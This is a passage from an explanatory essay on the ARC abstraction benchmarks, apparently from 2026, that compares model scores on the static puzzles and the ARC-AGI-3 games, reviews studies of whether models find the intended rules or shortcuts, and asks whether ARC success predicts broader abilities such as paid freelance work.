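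A 64 by 64 grid has thousands of cells, but these notes describe only a handful of objects, their states and the effects of the controls. On the Standard harness, a model relies on such notes on later turns, so its play would have suffered if they had left out something important.

When a harness called PRO-LONG also let Astra run code, Astra turned such descriptions into programs. In tu93, a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and another for the patrols' movements. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits these results jointly to the model and its tools, since the human testers could not run code.

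Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes the notes as support for his view, which he has defended for nearly a decade, that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world. He thinks the key open question is how robustly Astra can build them. The games are easy to describe in symbols because they are small and have fixed rules. The notes show that Astra can build a symbolic model of an unfamiliar game, but not how well it would do where the relevant objects and rules are less clear-cut.

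### Strong on puzzles, weak at games

Many models that solve most of the static puzzles still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. These figures come from ARC Prize's list:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |
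| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 90.2% | 61.4% | 10.1% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small score almost the same on both static tests, but Sonnet 5.5 scores 28 times as high on the games. Grok 4.7 does worse than DeepSeek's model on the puzzles and better on the games. Among models like these, a static score poorly predicts how well a model will learn by acting.

Part of the gap comes from the way ARC-AGI-3 is scored. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester gets only about 48% on the public games, and a model that understands a game but takes many unnecessary actions can lose most of the credit. Memory also affects scores, because a game can last hundreds of turns while a static puzzle fits into one prompt. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled when it had access to its earlier reasoning. The list doesn't name the harness for each model, so different harnesses may also explain some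 of the contrast between Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small.

These explanations don't seem sufficient to explain how DeepSeek's model scored. Its score of 5.8% is only slightly more than a model would get for completing just the tutorial of every six-level game as efficiently as people do. Either the model is much worse at exploring and setting goals than at inferring a rule from examples, or its scores on the static puzzles depend heavily on practice with similar ones. We can't tell which from its scores alone.

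Doing well on the static puzzles may still be necessary for doing well on the games. Every model on the list that scores above 70% on ARC-AGI-3 scores at least 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2. But GPT-5.6 had already scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July, when it could complete little of ARC-AGI-3 on the official harness.

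## Whether models use the intended abstractions

As the mirror puzzle showed, a solver can earn points with an unintended rule. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to find out which rules models use, mostly by asking the models to state their rules or apply them in new ways.

### Abstraction and its look-alikes

An abstraction is a rule or concept that leaves out incidental details and so applies to cases that look different. Someone who has the concept "tallest" can pick out the tallest tower in a picture, the tallest child in a class or the tallest bar in a chart.

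Suppose a puzzle has two demonstrations in which the input shows several towers and the output keeps only the tallest, which happens to be red both times. A solver that works by pattern matching finds the stored example most similar to the new grid and repeats what happened there, so it does well only on near-copies. Another solver might use the rule "keep the red tower". This is a shortcut, a rule that works because of a coincidence in the examples, and it fails when the tallest tower is blue. A solver that has the intended abstraction keeps the tallest tower whatever its colour.

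A solver can also compress the examples, or find a shorter description of them, without finding the intended abstraction. "Keep the red tower" and "keep the tallest tower" are about equally short and describe the two demonstrations equally well, so a solver looking for a short description can still choose the wrong rule.

The shortcut is also abstract, because it leaves out height just as the intended rule leaves out colour. Calling one of them the abstraction requires deciding which details are incidental, and the two demonstrations don't determine that. ARC's designers decide by appealing to the core knowledge that people share.

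### Performance and competence

Following the linguist Noam Chomsky, cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what somebody does on a particular occasion, from competence, the underlying ability. Performance can exceed competence, as when a student cheats in an exam, or fall short of it, as when a well-prepared student panics.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define performance and competence without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. They complain that AI researchers mostly use the distinction to discount a model's successes, not its failures.

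Some researchers doubt that the distinction between competence and performance makes sense for language models. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) cites Katzir's argument that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, so when models fail, "it is their competence that is at fault". The paper itself finds the distinction useful, because a model's probabilities for different sentences can contain information that its answers to questions do not.

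Performance on ARC is the number of grids a model gets right, and the competence in question is the ability to find and apply the intended abstraction.

### Many puzzles for one concept

Odouard and Mitchell (2022), in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks*, took two tasks solved by the program that came second in the 2020 ARC competition and tested whether it could solve new tasks based on the same concepts. One original task required picking the colour of the topmost stripe, and the other required moving every object to a red boundary. With three guesses per task, the program solved 29% of the new tasks about top and bottom and 8% of those about boundaries.

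Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023), in *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, extended this approach to 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside", "count" and "same and different". They wrote ten tasks by hand for each concept, with three test inputs per task, or 480 in total. They kept the tasks easier than ARC's. The tasks about sameness include keeping only objects with the same shape, keeping lines that run in the same direction, and checking whether two halves of a grid are identical.

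With three attempts per input, people averaged 91% across the concepts, the program that won the 2020 competition averaged 51%, and GPT-4 averaged 19%. The winning program, icecuber's brute-force search, solved half of these varied tasks, though nobody claims that it had concepts. A few tasks also have loopholes, such as a test input whose correct output is an exact copy of it. Varying the tasks makes shortcuts less likely to work but doesn't rule them out, so only a consistently high score across a concept's tasks is good evidence that a solver has the concept.

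Moskvichev and colleagues also compared people's mistakes with the programs' mistakes. Many human errors were near misses. One person copied an object into the right place but deleted the original, which suggests that the person understood copying but slipped in carrying it out. The programs' errors were harder to interpret.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues (2024), in *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?*, looked at errors more systematically. They gave small ARC-like puzzles, with one demonstration each, to visitors at an Amsterdam science museum and to dozens of language models. On the harder set, people aged 12 and over got 65% right and the models averaged 12%. Young children and models often copied one of the grids. When older children and adults got a puzzle wrong, they tended to apply the right concept but make a mistake, such as using the wrong colour.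 Models rarely did this, and more often produced something like an overlay of the input grids.

Two of the puzzles could be solved either by using the concepts of inside and outside or by deleting certain rows or columns. People who solved them used the spatial concept in 115 of 141 cases (82%). The models used it in one of seven cases, and seven is too few for a meaningful percentage.

Near misses are also hard to measure objectively. LeGris and colleagues found that the programs they studied did better than people on most mechanical measures of error. Somebody has to interpret a person's wrong grid to see that it reflects the right idea. A more direct method is to ask the solver what rule it used.

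### Asking models for their rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025, revised 2026), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues gave all 480 ConceptARC test inputs to OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Each model had one attempt and had to return an output grid and a rule in plain English. The human participants' rules came from unpublished data that Moskvichev and colleagues had collected for the original benchmark.

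The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups. An intended rule captures the concept the designer had in mind. An unintended rule fits all the demonstrations but relies on something else. An incorrect rule doesn't fit the demonstrations.

With the puzzles as text, o3 got 77% of the grids right at medium reasoning effort, against 73% for people on their first attempt. The researchers sorted the rules mainly for runs in which the models could also write and run Python code:

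| Model | Text: right grids | Text: right grids with an unintended or incorrect rule | Images: right grids | Images: intended rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% of them | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% of them | 5.8% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% of them | 6.9% | 14.4% |

When people produced a correct grid, they gave an unintended or incorrect rule about 7% of the time. In another 19% of cases, their rule was missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those cases raises the 7% to about 9%, still a third of o3's rate.

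If one counts only correct grids that came with the intended rule, o3 solved 55% of the test inputs, and people solved between 54% and 68%, depending on how many of the unclear rules were intended ones. By this measure, o3 loses its small lead in accuracy and is at best level with people.

With images, the score instead understates the models' grasp of the rules. All three models stated the intended rule more often than they drew the right grid, and Gemini stated it four times as often. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. This is hard to reconcile with Katzir's view, since a model that can state the rule but misreads the picture has some competence that its score doesn't reflect. Some of the failures on text were also of this kind. Counting correct grids in the wrong format raises Claude's text score without Python from 60% to 72.5%.

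### Removing the top and bottom objects

In one ConceptARC task, each input shows several coloured objects at different heights, and the output leaves out the highest and lowest. One person described the rule as "simply remove the top object and the bottom object only". Claude's rule was the same, in slightly different words.

Gemini's rule was to sort the objects by size, breaking ties by colour number, and remove the first two. The researchers classed this rule as unintended because it fitted every demonstration without using the intended abstraction. It gave the wrong grid on the test input. The rule from o3 was to remove every object of the smallest size, which did not fit all the demonstrations.

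An invented example shows how Gemini's rule can agree with the intended one and then diverge from it:

```
                            Objects from top to bottom:
                            colour number (size in cells)

Demonstration               2 (3)    7 (4)    5 (8)    3 (4)
   top and bottom           removes 2 and 3
   Gemini's rule            removes 2 and 3
   o3's rule                removes 2 only

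Test input                  6 (5)    1 (4)    8 (9)    4 (7)
   top and bottom           removes 6 and 4
   Gemini's rule            removes 1 and 6
```

In the demonstration, objects 7 and 3 are the same size, and Gemini's rule picks 3 because it is the lower number. A person looking at the picture would probably not think of this rule, because the numbers stand for colours, which have no order.

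An unintended rule can also give the right answer. In another task, the input is a row of colours and the output is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the values that occur least often, sort them and return the second smallest. On the test input this happened to be the middle colour.

Other unintended rules used a stand-in for the concept. When a task required finding the shape at the bottom of a stack, Claude chose the shape that filled the smallest share of its bounding box (the smallest rectangle that contains it). This often works because a partly covered shape shows fewer of its cells, but it would fail if a thin shape lay on top. The models had the most trouble with stacking tasks, where 71% of the text-based rules that fitted the demonstrations were unintended, compared with an average of 30% across all the concepts.

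Calculated from the published percentages, o3's grid accuracy in the text condition was about 96% when it stated the intended rule and about 55% when it stated an unintended one. The figures for Gemini are almost the same. Unintended rules are therefore a major cause of wrong answers, and they also lie behind some right answers, where the flaw is hidden.

### How far to trust the stated rules

A model may not have used the rule it states. The researchers found that the stated rule matched the grid that came with it in more than 90% of cases for every model. A match shows that the rule is related to the answer, but the model could still have found the grid in some other way and then written a rule to fit it, as people sometimes do.

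Sorting the rules required judgement. When four of the researchers independently sorted 192 of them, pairs of researchers agreed on about 85% of the rules on average. That agreement is good but leaves room for error in a difference of 20 points. The human data are also incomplete, because the original experiment recorded rules only for correct answers.

The most serious problem with the comparison is that people saw pictures while the models read numbers. A person who had to work from rows of digits might also notice that the removed objects had low numbers. The researchers concede this and say that nobody has tested it. They reply that they are challenging other people's inference from high scores on the number version to humanlike abstraction. That is fair, but the gap between 7% and 27% may still partly reflect the format. The format may also partly explain their finding that people's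 rules mention objects and shapes more often, while the models' rules mention cells, rows and values, since somebody who has only seen a table of numbers will naturally talk about rows and values.

The models' choice of rule also varied between runs. The researchers ran 48 of the test inputs three times, and on only about 55% of these did each model's rule fall into the same group every time. Across the four text conditions, o3 stated the intended rule at least once on 86% of the test inputs, so it could usually find the intended abstraction but did not reliably choose it over other rules that fitted the examples.

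These models are also far behind the current ones. GPT-6 Astra's notes from playing ARC-AGI-3 describe objects and their states, which suggests that newer models may rely less on single cells. But no study appears to have classified the rules of any model as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

### A test of the number code

The researchers did run one small test on a newer model, GPT-5.2. They took the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 and replaced each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged. They ran each version twice:

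| Test | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The model lost about a sixth of its score on the first test and a third on the second. A solver that treated the code as arbitrary should have lost nothing. The researchers conclude that training on ARC tasks made the model rely too heavily on the usual digits, and that it may also be using numerical shortcuts.

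Both explanations are plausible, but tokenization could also be the cause. A row of punctuation marks may split into tokens less evenly than a row of digits, which would make the grid harder to read. Repeating the test with the ten digits shuffled would help separate these causes, because the grids would look just as familiar but any shortcut based on the usual numbering would fail. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks in a code it had probably never seen used for ARC, so most of its ability on those tasks didn't depend on the digits.

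Familiar meanings can interfere with reasoning models in simpler tasks too. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) told models which word stood for which digit, then gave them sums written in that code. One sum read as a question about the capital of France. OpenAI's o1 sometimes answered such questions instead of doing the sum, whereas GPT-4o always treated them as sums.

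### Using the same rule in five ways

Someone who has understood a rule can normally do more with it than complete one grid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested this on the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1. After seeing the usual demonstrations, a model had to use the rule in five ways:

- **Definition:** write a Python program that carries out the rule.
- **Classification:** look at five new pairs of grids and say for each whether it follows the rule.
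- **Generation:** invent a new pair that follows the rule.
- **Editing:** repair a pair that breaks the rule.
- **Inversion:** given an output, find an input that would produce it.

Three of the five models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored between 84% and 89% on the ordinary version of the tasks. Gemini passed all five tests on 58% of the tasks, GPT-5.4 on 47% and Claude on 38%. Kimi K2.5 scored lowest on the ordinary version, at 63%, but passed all five tests about as often as Claude. No model passed all five tests on more than 8% of the 50 new tasks that the researchers wrote.

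Part of this drop comes from requiring five passes instead of one. A model that passes each test 85% of the time would pass all five only 44% of the time if its failures were independent (0.85^5). To check whether the variety of tests also matters, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 tasks where it had passed everything. Five different tests exposed at least one failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for a single test repeated five times. Variety does reveal some additional failures, but most look like ordinary unreliability, which would show up in any format.

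Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict their own rules. When a model had written a correct program but failed another test, its wrong answer agreed with the program 21% of the time on the public tasks. Low agreement is expected, because a wrong answer will almost always disagree with a correct program. Each test was also a separate conversation, so the model could not look back at what it had written. So a model can find the rule in one conversation and fail to apply it in another. A person who had worked out the rule would presumably remember it.

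The classification test gives a clearer sign of weak understanding. On the 50 new tasks, the models accepted 47% to 71% of the wrong pairs that people had made. These pairs often follow a rule close to the right one, so rejecting them requires knowing the exact rule.

PotARCin has no human baseline. The researchers showed each new task to two or three colleagues and kept it if at least one of them could produce the right grid, but nobody took all five tests. Many people who solve ARC tasks easily could not write the required Python program. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Their low scores show that they do not use rules dependably, but do not measure how far they fall short of people.

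### Ten test inputs instead of one

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, checked dependability in another way. They wrote software to generate 1,600 new ConceptARC-style tasks, a hundred for each concept, with ten test inputs per task. They tested only models with published weights. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, performed best.

Qwen solved 63% of the test inputs. It solved at least one of the ten inputs on 93% of the tasks, but all ten on only 23%. Only about 36% of the inputs it got right therefore belonged to tasks that it solved completely:

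```
23.2% of tasks × 10 inputs  /  (63.5% of all inputs)   ≈   0.36
```

An ordinary ARC task usually has one test input, and for a model like Qwen, one correct answer is weak evidence that it can apply the rule in general. Some of the failures may be mistakes in drawing the grid, but the difficulty also depended on the concept. Qwen did well where the rule depended on position, scoring 83% on tasks about the centre of something, but did poorly at comparing objects (36% on "same and different") and counting them (33%).

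### Looking inside the models

Because these models' weights are public, Mondorf and colleagues could also examine how the models represent the tasks. As a model reads a text, each of its layers turns the text so far into a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these lists right after the model read the demonstrations. If the lists for two tasks are similar, the model in some sense treats the tasks as alike.

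They then tested whether similar tasks had similar lists. For example, they checked whether a recolouring task's list was closer to that of another recolouring task than to that of a task with a different operation. In Qwen's middle layers, the task with the same operation was closer in up to 73% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. When they grouped tasks by ConceptARC's concepts instead, such as "inside and outside", the figure was 64.5%.

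The effect was almost as strong among tasks whose grids looked alike, so appearance doesn't explain it. Qwen seems to detect that two tasks both involve moving something, even if they look different and follow different rules. This is a form of abstraction across tasks, whereas an ordinary ARC score concerns abstraction within a single task. The groupings correspond more to what happens to the objects than to the spatial ideas the benchmark's designers intended.

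Mondorf and colleagues stress that their finding is a correlation and does not show that the model uses these groupings to solve tasks. Another of their results supports this caution by showing that a model can group rules sensibly and still fail to apply them. When they trained the image-processing network of Hu and colleagues on the demonstrations of the new tasks, it grouped the tasks by operation even more neatly than Qwen did, at 86%, but solved only 18% of the test inputs.

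Researchers can't yet apply the same method to the highest-scoring models. As Deliège, Beger and colleagues (2026) point out in *Implicit Rule Induction with Test-Time Task Embeddings in ARC-like Tasks*, those models are closed, so outsiders cannot extract their internal representations.

### Analogies with the everyday world

The benchmark *ARCANA* (October 2026), which is distinct from the small solver of the same name, contains 200 grid puzzles based on familiar things such as melting ice, pulleys and cats. In one puzzle, teal cells stand for ice and red cells for hot water. Ice melts only where it touches hot water, producing as many blue cells as there were teal and red cells together. Someone who notices the similarity to melting can guess the rule quickly, although the grids don't label anything as ice.

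The researchers tested 80 undergraduates, with at least six attempting each puzzle. With one attempt, they got 58% of the grids exactly right, or 69% if small errors are allowed. GPT-5.2 solved 48% exactly, but this counts any puzzle it solved at least once in twelve attempts. Gemini 3 Pro solved 29% and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 7%. The researchers left each model's reasoning effort at its default, which may partly explain Claude's low score.

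Students also had to say what the puzzle reminded them of. Those who gave a suitable analogy were more likely to get the grid right, though the correlation was moderate (0.39). The models showed a similar link. Gemini identified the pulley in all the pulley puzzles and solved two thirds of them, while GPT-5.2 never identified it and solved none.

When several rules fit a puzzle's demonstrations, its designers treat the one that people find most natural as correct. An ARCANA score therefore measures both how well a model can form analogies and how closely the rules it favors match those that people find natural.

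### Whether human concepts are the right standard

One objection is that a model can have good abstractions that aren't ours. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to assume that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. They judge competence by how general and flexible the model's method is. For example, a model that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would do it that way, but one that has memorised a huge table of sums can't, because it fails on sums outside the table.

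Some of the rules that the ConceptARC researchers classed as unintended look better by this standard. In a task about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to delete a magenta cell if it touched an empty area that reached the edge of the grid. The researchers call this a stand-in for containment, but being able to reach the edge without crossing a wall is a good definition of being outside. The rule is flawed because it would fail to delete the centre cell of a solid 3x3 magenta block. That is a mistake in applying an abstraction, much like the human near misses that Moskvichev and colleagues took as signs of understanding.

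Researchers also risk comparing models with an idealised person. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. The people in the ConceptARC study failed 27% of the test inputs on their first attempt, and some of their right answers rested on wrong rules too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats this kind of bias as the opposite of anthropomorphism, the error of reading human abilities too readily into a model's output.

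The ConceptARC researchers accept that unfamiliar methods can be valuable, such as for finding patterns in protein sequences that people have missed. But they argue that a model needs to share people's concepts to handle new cases as people expect and give explanations they can follow. For example, someone who shows an assistant three pictures with the top and bottom objects removed, then gives it a fourth, will expect it to remove the top and bottom objects, not the two smallest.

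The success rates of o3's rules seem to support this reply, but they don't show that unintended rules are less general. The unintended rules failed on almost half of the test inputs where o3 used them. However, the answer key comes from the intended rule, so any rule that gives a different output on the test input counts as wrong by definition. The 55% figure therefore shows only that unintended rules often give outputs people don't expect.

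This dispute doesn't matter for some of the rules. A rule that depends on colour 3 having a higher number than colour 2 will break if somebody renumbers the colours, even though the picture stays the same, so it fails by Millière and Rathkopf's standard as well as the human one. The rule about reaching the edge survives renumbering, and would also work on shapes and sizes of enclosure that the model had not seen. Sorting rules by which changes they survive would separate these two cases, which are both labelled "unintended".

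It is reasonable to judge models on ARC by whether they use human concepts, because Chollet designed it to measure a humanlike form of intelligence and its answer keys assume human priors. Those concepts are a poor standard for deciding whether a model can form abstractions at all. According to evidence from 2025, models usually used the intended rule when they answered correctly, but they relied on something else about three times as often as people did.

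## What success does and does not show

The best language models now solve nearly all the static ARC puzzles and, with a favourable harness, nearly all the games of ARC-AGI-3. Getting from those scores to a claim about intelligence takes an argument with four premises:

1. The tasks were new to the model and to the people who built it.
2. Solving a new task from a few examples requires finding a rule.
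3. The rule is an abstraction and not a trick that works only on grids.
4. The ability to find such rules extends beyond grids.

If the tasks were new and solving them required finding rules, the model worked out its answers instead of remembering them. If the rules were also abstractions, the model can form abstractions. But people use fluid intelligence on unfamiliar problems of every kind, so attributing it to a model also requires evidence from tasks other than grid puzzles.

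The conclusion depends on every premise, so it is less certain than any one of them. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be 41% (0.8^4).

### How new the tasks were

Nobody has reported a leak that could explain scores above 90% on hidden tasks, so the individual puzzles were almost certainly new to most of the systems that solved them. But high scores are evidence of fluid intelligence only if the rules were new too, at least as combinations, and Chollet and colleagues think that training on ARC-like material has made this less safe to assume for the first two versions.

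A test cannot reasonably require complete novelty, though, because nobody could solve a puzzle with nothing familiar in it. People who solve the mirror puzzle already know symmetry from seeing thousands of mirrors, but they have had little practice with coloured grids. A model may have had plenty of practice with both.

The premise is most plausible for ARC-AGI-3, because the organisers released few games and made the hidden ones different. But companies still had a reason to prepare for it. A forum commenter called intenex quotes a post by Chollet from February 2026, the month before the launch. Chollet expected the new test to last about a year, or less if companies targeted it as they had targeted ARC-AGI-2. It lasted six months. Companies may have trained their models on similar games, or the models may have improved faster than he expected.

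### A machine that only looks things up

Solving a new task may not require finding a rule. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block imagines a machine that raises a similar doubt about conversation. Its programmers have written down every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge's reply, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and so on.

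The machine would pass the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation, although it only looks up lines that somebody else wrote. Block concludes that intelligent behaviour is not enough for intelligence, because the kind of processing that produces the behaviour also matters.

The ARC equivalent would be a table with an answer for every possible puzzle. A puzzle with three demonstration pairs and one test input shows the solver seven grids:

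```
all grids 3x3      7 × 9 cells     =   63 cells    →   10^63 possible puzzles
all grids 9x10     7 × 90 cells    =  630 cells    →   10^630 possible puzzles
```

Most of these follow no sensible rule, but leaving them out would still leave a table too large to store. A table for just one rule on 9x10 grids would need an entry for every combination of four input grids. That is 10^360 entries, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

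Block knew that his machine might be impossible to build, but he was asking what intelligence is, so his argument only required that the machine be conceivable. The argument about ARC concerns real systems, so size matters. The language model in Frieder's competition entry has 176 billion weights, far too few to store such a table. If it solves puzzles it has not seen before, it must have found a rule, in the minimal sense of something much more compact than a list of answers that also works for new grids.

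Block's programmers also had to foresee every conversation. Hidden tasks exist to stop developers from foreseeing the test in the same way, so a lookup table is a worry only to the extent that the tasks weren't really new.

A table of rules would be far smaller than a table of answers. With 50 basic operations, there are only about six million four-step sequences, and a computer can try them all.

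### Trying stored operations until something fits

Pfister and Jud work at Lab42, a Swiss institute that hosted the ARC competitions of 2022 and 2023. In *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they argue that OpenAI's o3-preview succeeded roughly by trying combinations of operations until one fit. This can work on the static puzzles, they say, given enough computing power, because every rule combines operations from a small, finite set. Every puzzle also has exactly one right answer, so a solver can check a candidate rule on the demonstrations before it submits anything.

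As evidence that o3-preview did this, they cite its cost, then estimated at $3,460 per task, and Chollet's remark that it had to explore an enormous number of paths. They conclude that its score came from stored knowledge and computing power, not intelligence.

They also argue that the method would fail on most problems outside ARC, because mistakes there have consequences. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who tries the wrong manoeuvre can cause an accident. A robot can try out actions in a simulation, but in their view only where its developers already understand the situation well enough to simulate it.

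Another difference is that a solver in ARC already knows what kind of problem it faces. Someone planning a journey has to decide what matters, such as time and money, before comparing routes. Pfister and Jud think that framing the problem is often the harder part, and that ARC removes it because every task has the same form. They somewhat overstate this, since a solver still has to decide which cells belong together as an object, but the static puzzles do involve much less framing than most practical problems.

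Their account of o3-preview is less convincing. The model scored 75.7% with six samples per task, each about 56,000 tokens long. If stating and checking a rule takes 500 tokens, six samples have room for about 670 rules, while a blind search through four-command programs in a language of 100 commands would have to consider 100 million programs. The model's guesses must have been much better than blind. The cost they cite comes from the run with 1,024 samples, and later models matched that result for a few cents per task.

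Pfister and Jud are also wrong to write that a rule is correct exactly when it gives the right output for every demonstration pair. In the mirror puzzle, swapping the outer columns passes that check but fails on the test input. A solver that stops at the first rule that fits will therefore often be wrong.

Their own observations weaken the claim that the set of operations is small. They note that some tasks use logical operations such as AND and NOT, which Chollet's list of priors leaves out, and that it is unclear whether the list covers ideas one can derive from it, such as multiplication from addition. A solver that has to derive multiplication is doing more than choosing from a fixed set of operations.

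### Choosing well among candidates

A defender of o3 can accept that it tried many rules and reply that choosing well among them is the ability being tested. Chollet's 2019 sketch of a possible ARC solver also relies on choosing among candidates. It generates programs from basic operations, reusing pieces that helped with earlier tasks, ranks the programs by simplicity or likelihood, and submits the answers of the top three. Generating candidates is mostly a matter of computing power, so a good solver differs from a poor one in how it ranks them.

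Suppose a search finds 20 programs that fit all the demonstrations, each with a different output for the test input. A solver that picked two at random would be right 10% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, it needs a good way to judge which rules are likely. People make this kind of judgment when they choose mirroring without noticing that swapping the columns would also fit.

This seems a good answer to the claim that search can't be intelligent, but it leaves open where the sense of likelihood came from. A model would get the same score whether it acquired that sense from broad experience or from practice on hundreds of thousands of imitation puzzles. If it came from broad experience, it should be useful elsewhere, but if it came from the imitation puzzles, it may reflect only the habits of people who design ARC tasks.

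ARC-AGI-3 deals with part of Pfister and Jud's complaint. Trying things out uses up actions, and players have to work out for themselves what matters on the screen and what the goal is. GPT-6 Astra still needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. When it could run code, it also wrote simulations of games whose rules it had just learned, so rehearsal is possible even in situations that developers did not understand beforehand. But these games are more forgiving than driving, because a mistake wastes a few moves at most and the rules never change.

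### Tricks that work only on grids

A study by Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues provides the best direct evidence on whether models use abstractions or tricks. It found that o3's correct answers relied on unintended or incorrect rules about three times as often as people's did. The image-processing network that scored 60% on ARC-AGI-1 also shows that a system can solve many of the tasks after training only on grids.

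No comparable rule study covers the current models, but their scores set a rough limit on how often they can be using unintended rules. In the 2025 study, o3's grids were wrong about 45% of the time when it stated such a rule. If unintended rules fail equally often on ARC, a model that uses many of them can't score close to 100%:

```
                 Tasks      Largest share of tasks     If a second attempt
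                 missed     with unintended rules      rescues half the failures

ARC-AGI-1        1.5%       1.5 / 0.45  ≈  3%          ≈  7%
ARC-AGI-2        4.2%       4.2 / 0.45  ≈  9%          ≈  19%
```

These figures are for GPT-6.2, the highest scorer on both tests. The assumption may be too favourable, because a better model's unintended rules could give the same answers as the intended ones more often. Still, the leading models probably rely on unintended rules much less than o3 did.

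A model can also learn the intended rule but be able to apply it only to grids. For example, defining "inside" as having no open path to the edge of the grid works well on ARC. A person who understands containment can also apply it to tea in a cup, a clause in a contract or a suspect who cannot leave the country. ARC scores cannot show whether a model can do the same, because every ARC task uses grids.

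### Whether ARC scores predict anything else

Chollet originally argued that success on ARC would have wider significance, partly because ARC resembles intelligence tests, and people's scores on those tests predict their success at cognitive tasks in general. That relationship carries over only to machines organised like people. The rest of his argument assumed that the solver has the same priors as people, and language models don't.

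The better way to find out what success on ARC shows is to measure how it relates to success on real-world tasks. Chollet recommended doing this for benchmarks in general, and wrote that researchers could do it for machines once ARC solvers existed. Many solvers now exist, and the results so far are mixed.

Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) compares Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result with two broader rankings. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, eight times the score of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose index covers knowledge, coding and reading comprehension, gave both models 61 points and gave 66 to Claude Fable 5.1, which had done worse than Astra on ARC-AGI-2. The research group Epoch AI, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, ranked Astra clearly first.

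An eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 came with no gain on one broad index but the top position on another. The gain may have been narrow, or Artificial Analysis may mostly measure knowledge and practised skill, which a model could have or lack regardless of its ability to learn a new game.

Paid work provides a harder test. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as what a human professional produced. Anthropic published scores for three models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). The ARC scores beside them come from ARC Prize:

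| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 99.9% | about 21% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.3% | – | about 21% |

Fable 5.2 gets a nearly perfect score on the games but does worse than the professionals on most of the projects. Astra scores slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on both ARC tests but does about half as well on the projects. At this level, a model's ARC score does not indicate how much paid work it can do.

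But the contrast between 97.7% and 41.3% doesn't show that Fable 5.2 lacks fluid intelligence. ARC compares models with members of the public, while the Remote Labor Index compares them with professionals. Without training, few people who are good at unfamiliar puzzles could match specialists in one line of freelance work, let alone many. The projects also require professional knowledge and long stretches of careful work, so a model could fail for reasons unrelated to how well it learns.

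Three models with nearly identical ARC scores don't show that ARC predicts nothing. Testing that would require models with scores from across the whole range. Similarly, if everyone in a group got full marks on an arithmetic test, the marks can't predict who will be the best accountant, though they might in a more varied group.

When the Remote Labor Index appeared, the best agent scored 2.5%, and the leading models' ARC-AGI-2 scores were also far lower than they are now. Scores on both have since risen, but this is little evidence of a link between them. Newer models are better at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rise together.

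A more informative comparison would use models of similar age whose ARC results differ. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, for example, have similar scores on the static puzzles, but Sonnet scores much higher on the ARC-AGI-3 games. If Sonnet were also much better at unfamiliar work, but not at work that mainly requires knowledge, that would support the idea that the games measure something general.

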